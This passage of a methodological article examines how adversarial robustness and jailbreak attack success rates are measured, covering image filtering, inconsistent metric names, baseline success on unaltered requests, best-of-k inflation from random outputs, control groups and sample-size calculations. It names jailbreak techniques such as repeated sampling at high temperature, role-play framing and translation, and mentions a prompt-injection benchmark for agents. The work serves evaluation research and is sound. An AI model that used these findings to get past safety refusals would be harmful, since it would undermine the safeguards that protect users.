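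The 12.5-point figure matches the opposite direction, from ViT-B to ViT-L, where the rates ran from 38.7% to 51.2% and the same calculation predicts a range of 11.8 points. Ozbulak and colleagues give detailed results for seven pairs of models. With projected gradient descent, the observed ranges average 12.5 points and the predicted ones 11.2, so sampling explains about nine-tenths of the spread. One of the observed ranges is 13.6 points, so "up to 12.5" is slightly too low. A few results with the other attacks are harder to explain by sampling. For images built on ViT-L and tested on AlexNet, the Carlini–Wagner rates ran from 6.1% to 18.2%, a range of 12.1 points where sampling predicts about 7.8.

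An experimenter draws only one sample. If the pool's true rate is 67%, about 95% of samples of 1,000 images would have rates within 2.8 percentage points of it. This is the usual uncertainty of a percentage based on 1,000 images, and sampling chance explains it without any assumption that some images are unsuitable.

The difference between kinds of images is much larger. Ozbulak and colleagues added ordinary noise and contrast changes to 19,025 images, without using an attack algorithm, and found that 9,615 were misclassified by at least one model. They call these images fragile. No model misclassified the other 9,410, and attacks on those images transferred far less often.

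They also looked for a way to spot fragile images that needed less computation. A classifier gives each class a probability, and they divided the second-highest probability by the highest. A ratio near one means the classifier almost chose another class. They compared the 10% of images with the highest ratios to the 10% with the lowest, again using projected gradient descent.

| Built on → tested on | Easiest tenth to attack | All 19,025 | Hardest tenth to attack |
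|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 86.0% | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 88.2% | 34.2% | 1.7% |

For the two vision transformers, the lowest draw from the easiest tenth of images (83.2%) was far above the highest draw from the hardest tenth (57.1%). The gap is too large to be sampling error. It is a selection effect, and filtering can produce one too because it changes how many easy and hard images stay in the test. All 19,025 images had already passed the strict filter, which required all seven models to classify them correctly. The images it removed are probably even more fragile, since at least one model misclassified them before any attack, but Ozbulak and colleagues did not attack those.

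Their remedy is less convincing. When they removed the quarter of the images with the highest ratios and the quarter with the lowest, the range of transfer rates from ViT-B to ViT-L fell from 12.5 to 7.6 points, which they present as more stable experimentation. But each image either transfers or does not, so the standard error of the transfer rate depends on the rate itself and the number of images, not on how varied the images are. The average rate on the remaining images was 42.0%, so 10,000 simple random draws should still have spanned about 11 points. Trimming changes which images the rate describes, but there is no clear reason it should make the rate more precise.

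### Clashing names in papers and software

Readers can't rely on the name of a published rate to know which images it covers. Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the documentation of a software library, defines "adversarial accuracy" as the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct. In the running example that is 380/760, or 50%, so a reader who took it for robust accuracy would overestimate robust accuracy by 12 points. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of another library, uses "robust" for performance on all samples and "adversarial" for performance on samples the model initially got right. The distinction is useful, but few readers would guess it from the terms.

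HEART also suggests subtracting either figure from clean accuracy to show how well a model withstands an attack. This works for robust accuracy, where 76% minus 38% gives the boundary error, 38 points. It fails for adversarial accuracy, which has a different denominator from clean accuracy. If an attack had no effect, adversarial accuracy would be 100% and the difference would be 76 − 100 = −24 points.

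Readers can't rely on the name "attack success rate" to know which inputs were counted, either. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) divide by all samples and describe the rate as giving the same information as robust accuracy, from the attacker's side. They report a 100% success rate for AutoAttack against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 87% clean accuracy. If the images the classifier already got wrong had stayed in the denominator without counting as successes, the rate could not have exceeded 87%. The researchers must have either counted those images as successes or left them out, and the formula doesn't show which.

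*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a benign sample as one that the model classifies correctly, but its formula for the attack success rate counts every wrong answer on 1,000 altered images. This may inflate the rate for one of the defended models, which had adversarial training. A basic transfer attack has a success rate of 39.7% against that model and only 7.5% against an undefended vision transformer. Several stronger attacks raise the first figure by barely a percentage point. The most likely explanation is that the defended model misclassifies more than a third of the images without any attack. If so, most of the 39.7% is natural error, and a reader could easily conclude that the defence makes the model easier to fool.

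For the running example, the definitions give the following values.

| Name | Used by | Images in the denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | Croce and colleagues, HEART | 1,000 | 38% |
| Adversarial accuracy | Holistic AI, HEART | 760 | 50% |
| Attack success rate | Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 62% |

Yu and colleagues calculate their "fooling rate" by dividing by the number of altered images that fooled the source model, whereas Lemeire and colleagues use the same name for the conditional success rate.

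### Choosing a rate for the question

Advocates of filtering can reply that robust accuracy combines clean accuracy with the attack's success rate. Suppose a new version of the classifier in the running example has a robust accuracy of 42% instead of 38%. Its clean accuracy may have risen from 76% to 84% while the attack still succeeds on half of the correctly classified images. Or its clean accuracy may be unchanged while the attack's success rate has dropped from 50% to about 45%. The classifier is harder to fool only in the second case. A researcher studying why small perturbations work needs to know which of these happened, and can't tell from robust accuracy alone.

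This is a good objection to reporting robust accuracy alone, but it does not justify ranking models by the conditional rate. *VanillaBench* keeps clean and robust accuracy separate because any single score that combines them hides information. Readers who have both accuracies can calculate the conditional rate, but they cannot recover either accuracy from the conditional rate alone.

Both numbers are also what a deployer needs when an attacker reaches only some of the inputs. If a share $q$ of inputs comes under attack, and these are otherwise typical, overall accuracy is

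$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

The robust ImageNet model from *VanillaBench* discussed earlier has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, and the best ordinary model has 91.0% clean accuracy. If the ordinary model gets nothing right under attack, the two models have equal overall accuracy when $q$ is about 16%. When a smaller share of inputs is attacked, the ordinary model makes fewer mistakes. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which is doubtful because an attacker will aim for the most harmful ones. A deployer worried about those would choose the robust model at a lower $q$.

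The right rate depends on what the experimenter is comparing. The conditional success rate is the clearest measure for comparing two attacks on one fixed model. Robust accuracy reported alongside clean accuracy is better for choosing between models, because the conditional rate can favour a model that is less accurate both with and without an attack. A common set is appropriate for testing whether one model resists perturbations better than another on images that both classify correctly, provided that the experimenter states how many images were excluded and does not present the result as the models' overall robustness. For an untargeted attack on a deterministic classifier, readers can calculate the first two measures from three counts: the images tested, those classified correctly before the attack, and those still classified correctly after it. A common-set comparison also needs the result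 for each image.

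## Language models: requests that succeed without an attack

A harmful request that a language model answers without an attack is much like an image that a classifier already misclassifies. Anyone can get the answer by sending the request unchanged, so an attack adds nothing. The share of such requests is the *baseline success rate*. It corresponds to the 24% of images that the classifier in the running example got wrong before any attack. As with those images, experimenters disagree about whether to count these requests.

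Deciding which inputs to count is harder for language models than for image classifiers. A misclassified image is plainly a mistake, but an answered request may mean that the model's safeguards failed, that the model was right to answer, or that the judge misjudged the answer. Language models' outputs are also usually partly random, so a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

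### Baseline rates and harmless requests

*Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024) compares 17 attack methods on eight models, using a set of 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of use that AI companies forbid. The published version, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu et al., 2025), extends the tests to nine models.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined the baseline rates reported for these requests, which ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B. So about 50 to 83 of the 160 requests, depending on the model, succeeded unaltered on the first try. In some categories, such as adult content, the rates were as high as 0.8 to 0.94.

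They read the requests and found that many were not harmful. One is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's usage policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one of them would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the ten are questions about whether the model *can* do something forbidden, and don't include enough detail for the model to do it. When the question was whether it could produce policy proposals for a candidate, Llama 3 replied with a request for more information.

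A baseline of 0.52 is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe about half the time. The harmless requests also raise the rates measured under attack. Chu et al. report success rates above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and conclude that the attacks work best in a category that OpenAI explicitly prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading because most of the requests in that category are not clear violations.

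Experimenters should read the requests and remove harmless ones before running any model. Every model then gets the same test set, and chance doesn't affect the selection. Removing a request because a particular model answered it is a different procedure with different problems.

### Dropping, keeping or subtracting

Suppose all 160 requests are harmful and the model answers 50 of them without an attack. The attack gets answers to 66 of the 110 requests that the model had refused. It also confuses the model on 10 of the 50 requests that the model had answered, so only 40 of those still succeed. The experimenter could report this in three ways.

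| Treatment of the 50 answered requests | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 66 / 110 | 60% |
| Keep them and report the baseline as well | 106 / 160 and 50 / 160 | 66%, baseline 31% |
| Report the difference | (106 − 50) / 160 | 35 points |

Dropping the requests that succeed without an attack gives the conditional success rate, and keeping them is equivalent to reporting error under attack next to clean accuracy. The difference between the success rates with and without the attack is a net effect, because 66 requests succeeded only with the attack and 10 succeeded only without it.

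In jailbreak experiments, such losses can exceed the gains. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tests eight attacks on three small models with 50 harmful requests. With a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, as the judge, Vicuna answered 24% of the unaltered requests. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded on only 6%, a difference of −18 percentage points, although it could pick the best of four responses.

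The same experiment shows why a rate under attack is hard to interpret without its baseline. The DeepInception attack succeeded on 30% of the requests with Llama 2 and 32% with Vicuna, but the baseline was 0% for Llama 2 and 24% for Vicuna. The attack therefore added 30 points for Llama 2 and 8 for Vicuna, even though the rates under attack were similar. Eight points is four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance.

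The difference between the two rates isn't enough either. A rise from 5% to 40% and a rise from 55% to 90% are both 35 points, but a company deciding whether to release the model would want to know which had occurred. If a report keeps every harmful request and gives both rates, readers can calculate the difference themselves. The case against dropping requests would be modest if models always responded in the same way, but it is much stronger when their responses are random.

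### Why dropping fails when answers are random

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four *temperatures* (settings that control how random the choice of words is). A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5% to 12% of the requests received more than one label. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge.

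If the experimenter submits each request once without an attack and drops those that the model answers, some of the remaining requests are ones the model refused only by chance. The model may answer these during the attack even if the attack has no effect.

The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Let each request have its own chance $p$ of getting an answer on any single attempt, and let attempts on the same request be independent. The experimenter keeps a request if the model refuses it once, which has probability $1-p$. Now take an "attack" that changes nothing and sends the same request again. The probability that the model first refuses and then answers is $p(1-p)$. Averaging over all requests, the useless attack has a success rate among the kept requests of

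$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]}.$$

For a deterministic model, every $p$ is 0 or 1, so $p(1-p)$ is always zero and the useless attack never succeeds. This is why the filter is safe for ordinary image classifiers. For an illustration with random answers, let $p$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

$$E[p(1-p)]=\int_0^1 (p-p^2)\,dp=\tfrac12-\tfrac13=\tfrac16, \qquad E[1-p]=\tfrac12,$$

and the rate is $\tfrac16 \big/ \tfrac12 = \tfrac13$. Out of 600 requests, the model would refuse 300 on the first attempt and then answer 100 of those 300 on the second. The experimenter would report a 33% success rate for an attack that did nothing.

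Many jailbreak papers report a *best-of-k success rate*, which counts a request as a success if at least one of $k$ attempts works. The useless attack fails on a kept request only if the model refuses all $k$ further attempts. Together with the first refusal, that makes $k+1$ refusals in a row, with probability $(1-p)^{k+1}$. With $p$ spread evenly, the average of this is $1/(k+2)$, so the best-of-k rate among the kept requests is

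$$1-\frac{E[(1-p)^{k+1}]}{E[1-p]}=1-\frac{1/(k+2)}{1/2}=\frac{k}{k+2}.$$

At $k=1$ this is the 33% found above. At $k=10$ it is 10/12, or 83%.

An even spread is an extreme assumption. It implies a baseline of 50% and hardly any requests that the model always refuses, whereas most of Larsen's requests received the same label all 20 times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a more flexible description, the Beta distribution, whose two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how the values of $p$ are spread between 0 and 1. They show that the average chance of no success in $k$ attempts is

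$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. An even spread is the case $\alpha=\beta=1$. Keeping only requests that the model refused once raises $\beta$ by one, and with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$ the formula gives $2/(k+2)$, in agreement with the result above.

The next table gives the useless attack's success rate among the kept requests for three assumptions about $p$. The values 0.4 and 4 come from a simulation by Feng and colleagues. The last row is for a model that always refuses three-quarters of the requests, with $p$ spread evenly over the rest.

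| Spread of $p$ before dropping | Baseline | 1 attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 50% | 33% | 83% | 96% |
| Beta, $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=4$ | 9% | 7% | 37% | 63% |
| Zero for three-quarters, even for the rest | 12.5% | 5% | 12% | 14% |

These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any particular model. They show that the baseline rate is a poor guide to the size of the problem. The second row has a lower baseline than the third, but its best-of-50 rate is more than four times as high because it includes many requests with a small but nonzero chance of an answer. These requests nearly always pass the filter and then have 50 chances to succeed.

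Even with a stricter filter, the useless attack can have a high success rate. If the experimenter keeps only the requests that the model refuses $m$ times in a row, the even spread gives a best-of-k rate of $k/(k+m+1)$. With ten refusals required and ten further attempts, the attack succeeds on 10/21 of the kept requests, or 48%.

The same thing happens with image classifiers that use randomness. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. If such a classifier gets a given image right with probability $c$, it gets it right $N$ times in a row with probability $c^N$, so an attacker becomes more likely to succeed by resubmitting the same image. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell as the number of submissions rose, but it stayed level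 for a version of the defence that reused the same noise every time. The derivation above also applies here if "refused" is replaced by "classified correctly" and $p$ is the chance of an error.

### A control group with the same number of attempts

The remedy is to run the experiment on unaltered requests as well. This control should use the same requests, model settings, judge and number of attempts per request as the attack. The effect of the attack is its best-of-k rate minus the control's. Both Chouldechova and colleagues and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommend this kind of comparison, and the latter also asks for a single-attempt baseline. That baseline shows what an ordinary user would get, but it can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of trying more often.

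An experimenter who has already dropped the answered requests can still run a control by making fresh attempts, without the attack, at each request that was kept. Suppose an attack has a best-of-10 rate of 90% on these requests. If $p$ was spread evenly, the control would reach 83%, so the attack added 7 points. An experimenter who assumed a baseline of zero, because the model had refused every request in the set, would attribute all 90 points to the attack.

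Deciding what counts as an attempt takes some care. If an attack produces 25 responses and reports the best, the control should have 25 too, even if only a few of them reach the final judge. Equal numbers of responses still don't mean equal effort, because some attacks need extra computation or help from other models. An experimenter interested in cost should report that separately. (Repeated attempts also don't enlarge the sample of requests: 50 attempts at each of 160 requests are not 8,000 independent observations.)

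The comparison also depends on the number of attempts, $k$. With enough attempts, the control succeeds on every request that the model has any chance of answering, so even a very effective attack can add little. An attack that works rarely but on many requests looks weak when $k$ is one. The ranking of two attacks can therefore reverse as $k$ grows. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one with the lower success rate on the first attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth.

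*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a larger reversal. On Vicuna, DeepInception had a success rate of 32% with one response per request, while an attack that rewrites the request had a rate of 64% with 25 responses. With five responses each, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The rewriting attack was also reduced from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

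Plotting the attacked and control rates against the number of attempts is better than reporting them at a single $k$. This needn't take very many attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the best-of-1,000 rate, with an average error of less than two percentage points.

### Evidence from Llama 2 and later models

A well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that varies the model's settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, it had a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an established attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this comparison was unmatched, because the new attack's result was selected from 392 responses to each request, eight at each of 49 settings, while the established attack had a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds is $1-0.99^{392}$,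 or 98%. If every request had the same chance, 0.56% per response would be enough to produce the reported 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to one between two-year survival under one medical treatment and three-year survival under another.

They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests, but gave a small chance of success to others that had practically none. A small chance hardly affects the average, but it makes at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely. Most of the apparent advantage of certain settings therefore came from the number of attempts.

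On the 160 requests from Chu et al., Llama 2 7B Chat had a baseline success rate of 0.31 with one response per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request at a temperature of 2.0, at least one succeeded for 0.83 of the requests. (The resemblance to the 83% in the derivation is a coincidence.) The best of the 17 attacks on this model had a reported success rate of 0.88, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 0.6.

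This is strong evidence that much of an attack's success rate can come from repetition, but it does not show that the best attack added only five points. The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, and a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high. A proper control would use the same settings as the attack. In addition, many of the 160 requests are harmless, so there is little reason for a model to keep refusing them.

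Llama 2 is also old. It dates from 2023, so its rates are weak evidence about the systems that companies offer in late 2026. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, has newer measurements, but its resampling test uses Llama 2 again. The researchers sent each of their 50 unaltered requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. The success rate had been zero with one response per request. With 100, it was 50% when Qwen3-30B judged the responses and 100% under a rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated the rate at about 42%.

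Under the same judge, the best of the eight attacks on Llama 2 reached 30%, compared with 50% for the unaltered requests. However, the attacks produced between one and 25 responses per request, while the unaltered requests had 100 each, so this comparison is also unmatched, this time in favour of the unaltered requests.

An earlier experiment, in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to a matched control. It allowed 50 responses per request on Llama 3.1 8B and found success rates of 84% with an attack and 46% without one. On these figures, the attack added 38 points, and repetition accounts for more than half of the 84%. Allowing 1,000 responses to each unaltered request raised the control rate only to 65%.

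## How large an effect the experiment should be able to detect

A few dozen requests per group are enough to detect a gap as large as the 38 points Beyer and colleagues found. If their attack had raised the success rate only from 46% to 51%, they would have needed nearly 1,600 per group. An experimenter therefore has to choose a *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true effect that an experiment of a given size detects with a stated power. The sample sizes below assume 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level unless stated otherwise.

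### Cohen's d and the number of inputs

*Cohen's d* is the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation, which measures how far individual values typically lie from their mean. Suppose an experimenter records a classifier's loss on one group of unaltered images and a separate group of attacked images. If the two means differ by 0.3 and the losses within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6, then $d = 0.5$.

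Most attack experiments measure the same images before and after the attack, which is a *paired comparison*. The paired form, $d_z$, takes the change on each image and divides the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}, \qquad d_z=\frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}.$$

The required numbers of inputs are approximately

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{d_z^2}, \qquad n_{\text{per group}}=\frac{2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}.$$

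For a two-sided 5% test, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. The squared sum is about 7.85, which gives these sizes.

| Effect size | Pairs | Inputs in each of two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 197 | 393 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 25 |

These figures use the normal approximation. A paired t-test, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, needs two more pairs in each row. Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. *How big a sample do I need?*, a textbook chapter on trials of treatments, gives the power of the two-group design for a range of sizes. With 50 people per group, power is 70% for an effect of 0.5 and 17% for 0.2.

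The two forms of $d$ are easy to confuse. If both measurements have the same standard deviation and their correlation is $r$, then $d_z = d/\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. Losses on the same image before and after an attack may be strongly correlated, because some images are hard with or without the attack. With $r = 0.9$, a $d$ of 0.2 corresponds to a $d_z$ of 0.45, which requires 40 pairs rather than the 197 required for a $d_z$ of 0.2. A planner who takes an effect size from a published paper therefore needs to know which form it is.

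### What d means when the outcome is a flip

Many attack experiments record only whether the classifier's answer was right. If the experimenter keeps only inputs that were right at the start, the change on each input is 1 if the attack turns it and 0 if it does not. Let $p$ be the flip rate, which on such a set is the conditional success rate. The mean change is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

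$$d_z=\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}, \qquad p=\frac{d_z^2}{1+d_z^2}.$$

Effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore correspond to flip rates of 3.8%, 20% and 39%. In the running example, the attack flips half of the 760 initially correct images, so $d_z$ is 1. If the experimenter counts all 1,000 images, and the 240 misclassified ones stay wrong, the flip rate is 38% and $d_z$ falls to 0.78, even though the attack flips the same 380 images.

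### Choosing a target

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as "small", "medium" and "large" effects in behavioural research, for use when a researcher has no better basis for choosing an effect size. These values suit that field reasonably well. According to *How big a sample do I need?*, effective educational and therapeutic treatments seldom have effects above 0.3 or 0.4.

Effects in attack experiments rarely fall in this range. An attack that turns 90% of images has a $d_z$ of 3, while the difference between two competing attacks may have a $d_z$ well below 0.2. Someone who plans for a "medium" effect would test 32 images, which is nearly enough to detect an attack that turns a fifth of them but far too few to tell which of two good attacks is better.

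Earlier results are a more specific guide, but published effects tend to be larger than typical ones because journals and conferences favour striking findings. Results from a small pilot are also noisy. If an attack flips the model's prediction on four of 20 pilot images, the estimated flip rate is 20%, but the result is also compatible with a true rate of 6%, which would require a sample more than three times as large.

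The textbook chapter's preferred starting point is the smallest effect that would matter to anyone. If attackers send a platform 100,000 altered images a month, a difference of one percentage point between two defences means 1,000 more images getting through, and the platform's owner can decide whether preventing that is worth the cost of switching. This is a better basis for a target than a label such as "medium", although it may require more images than the experimenter can test. If the two defences give different outcomes on 15% of images, detecting a one-point difference takes about 11,800 images, even when both defences are tested on every image. An experimenter who can test only 1,000 should calculate and report the smallest difference that number can detect.

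That calculation should be done before the experiment. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warns against computing power afterwards from the observed effect. A large observed effect then gives high "power", whatever the true effect is.

### Margins, distances and percentages

Cohen's $d$ works best for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as the loss, the smallest perturbation that fools the model, or the margin between the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class. These outcomes contain information that a count of flipped labels discards. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked people and a language model to rewrite statements to fool a classifier that labels statements as truthful or deceptive. Their main outcome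 was the change in the classifier's confidence in its original label. On that scale, a fall from 90% to 60% is a considerable effect even though the label stays the same, while a fall from 55% to 45% is a much smaller effect that flips the label. To make attacks comparable, they used only statements that the classifier labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

However, average confidence can fall without any input changing class. A test on margins can show that an attack pushes inputs towards the decision boundary, but readers still need the flip rate to know how often the model fails. Skewed outcomes are also a problem, because a few very large distances inflate the standard deviation and shrink $d$.

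Scores from a judge are somewhere in between. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) rates the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5 and compares prompt versions with the Mann–Whitney test, because the scores are not normally distributed. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. It also treats the two sets of scores as independent, so using the same prompts twice doesn't increase its power.

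For two percentages from separate groups, the matching effect size is *Cohen's h*:

$$h=\left|2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|, \qquad n_{\text{per group}}=\frac{2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{h^2}.$$

Percentages near 0 or 100 vary less from sample to sample than percentages near 50, and the arcsine corrects for this. A rise from 50% to 55% has an $h$ of 0.10 and needs about 1,565 inputs per group, while a rise from 90% to 95% is also five points but has an $h$ of 0.19 and needs about 424. This makes $h$ useful for planning, but few readers can picture an $h$ of 0.19, so the difference in percentage points is better for reporting.

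### Does the attack do anything?

Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items. It also applies to one classifier before and after an attack. The test uses only the *discordant pairs*, the inputs whose outcomes differ between the two conditions. Let $b$ be the number classified correctly only in the first condition and $c$ the number classified correctly only in the second. If the conditions are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to count toward $b$ or $c$. The large-sample version of the test computes $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, and the exact version compares $b$ with a binomial distribution with $b+c$ trials and probability $1/2$.

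If the test set includes only inputs that a deterministic classifier gets right, every discordant pair goes from right to wrong. Five flips give a two-sided p-value of $2\times(1/2)^5 = 0.063$ and six give 0.031, so the exact test needs at least six flips to reach significance at the 0.05 level. Its power is the probability that the attack produces six or more. At a flip rate of 1%, about 790 inputs give 80% power, which means drawing about 1,040 images if clean accuracy is 76%.

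The next table shows how the formula for $d_z$ compares with the exact test.

| Flip rate | $d_z$ | Inputs by the $d_z$ formula | Power of the exact test at that size | Inputs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 778 | 79% | 790 |
| 3.8% | 0.2 | 197 | 77% | 205 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 32 | 64% | 39 |
| 39% | 0.8 | 13 | 40% | 19 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 8 | 14% | 15 |

The formula works adequately for small effects but is inaccurate for large ones. With 13 inputs and a flip rate of 39%, the attack flips about five inputs on average, but significance requires six.

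This test sets a strange standard for a deterministic classifier, though, because one flip already proves that the perturbation can change the classifier's answer. The rule of six assumes that a flip could go either way, but after the filter, images can only flip from right to wrong. Six flips are also weak evidence for the attack algorithm itself, because random noise of the same size would flip a few images too. A more useful experiment applies the attack and random noise to the same images and compares the results. Discordant pairs can then go in either direction, as the test assumes.

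If the model's outputs are random, some of the kept requests would change from refused to answered even without an attack, so the experimenter has to compare the attack with a control group, not with the original refusals. Larsen found that a single Llama 3.1 8B answer disagrees with the majority label for the same prompt about 7.5% of the time.

### Is one attack better than another?

Almost any modern attack on an undefended model does something, so papers more often need to show that a new attack beats an old one. Suppose that the old attack turns 50% of initially correct images and the new one turns 55%. With a separate group of images for each attack, the required size is

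$$n_{\text{per group}}=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

or about 1,560 images per group and 3,120 in all.

Running both attacks on the same images is nearly always better. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two rates and $\psi$ the share of images on which exactly one of the attacks succeeds. The number of images is then about

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi}+z_\beta\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

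If only the new attack succeeds on 10% of images and only the old one succeeds on another 5%, $\psi$ is 15% and the experiment needs about 470 images. At 76% clean accuracy, the experimenter must draw about 617 to have that many left after filtering. The saving depends heavily on how often the two attacks agree.

| Only the new attack succeeds | Only the old attack succeeds | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
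| 5% | 0% | 155 |
| 10% | 5% | 469 |
| 15% | 10% | 783 |
| 27.5% | 22.5% | 1,568 |

The last row is for attacks whose successes are unrelated. Even then, pairing needs only as many images as one of the two separate groups, which is half the total. Two attacks from the same family mostly succeed on the same fragile images, so they should be much closer to the top of the table.

The share of discordant images is hard to predict. Card and colleagues suggest estimating it from validation data, from past results or, failing both, from moderate assumptions. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, how often two models agreed on the validation data predicted almost perfectly how often they agreed on the test data. In an attack experiment, the equivalent is to run both attacks on a few hundred images outside the test set. The estimate requires a result for every image, which most papers don't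 publish.

An experimenter who expects a gap of 24 points or more between paired conditions doesn't need thousands of prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tests a guardrail, a separate safety layer around a model, with two versions of each of 100 attack prompts. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack's success rate differed between the versions by at least 24 points, and each of these differences was significant by McNemar's exact test. The smallest, from 52% to 28%, has a p-value of 3 in a million. In the tenth comparison, both rates were zero.

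*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) can detect only large differences between conditions. It tests whether AI agents carry out authorised instructions and refuse unauthorised ones, including instructions hidden in documents. Each of three attack families has 45 pairs of scenarios, and a model passes a pair only if it handles both scenarios correctly. The paper reports a minimum detectable effect of 18.5 points if the result differs between two conditions for ten of the 45 pairs, and 42.4 points if it differs for all 45. When ten pairs differ, nine have to change in the same direction for the effect to be statistically significant.

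Giving models a label for the source of each document, along with other context, raised the average pass rate from 5.8% to 49%, an increase far above the lower of these thresholds. The evidence for a smaller effect is weaker. In one family, six of ten models did worse with a source label and a list of the user's permissions than with the label alone. The largest drop was 15.6 points, a net loss of seven pairs out of 45, which would be significant under McNemar's exact test only if at most one pair changed in the opposite direction.

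Some experimenters plan for precision instead of power. *QShield* (2026), a study of attacks on networks that are part quantum circuit, justifies 500 images per dataset by the margin of error, which is at most 4.4 points either side of a single rate. An experiment comparing two separate groups of 500 could reliably detect only a larger difference, about 8.9 points for rates near 50%. However, *QShield* compares its models on the same images, which lowers the minimum detectable difference to about 4.8 points if 15% of the images are discordant.

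### More answers to each question

Language models give an experimenter another way to gain power, because the same question can produce many answers. Miller gives a formula for comparing models A and B on the same $n$ questions:

$$n=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap between the models varies from one question to the next. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. For a jailbreak, A and B can be the same model with and without the attack. The outcome must then be the average success rate over attempts, because the best-of-k rate follows a different formula.

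With $\omega^2 = 1/9$ and no randomness in the answers, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. That minimum is optimistic for a test that scores each answer as a success or a failure. If both models' answers are random with $\sigma^2 = 1/6$, the value when the probabilities of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a test with one answer per question needs almost 3,900 questions.

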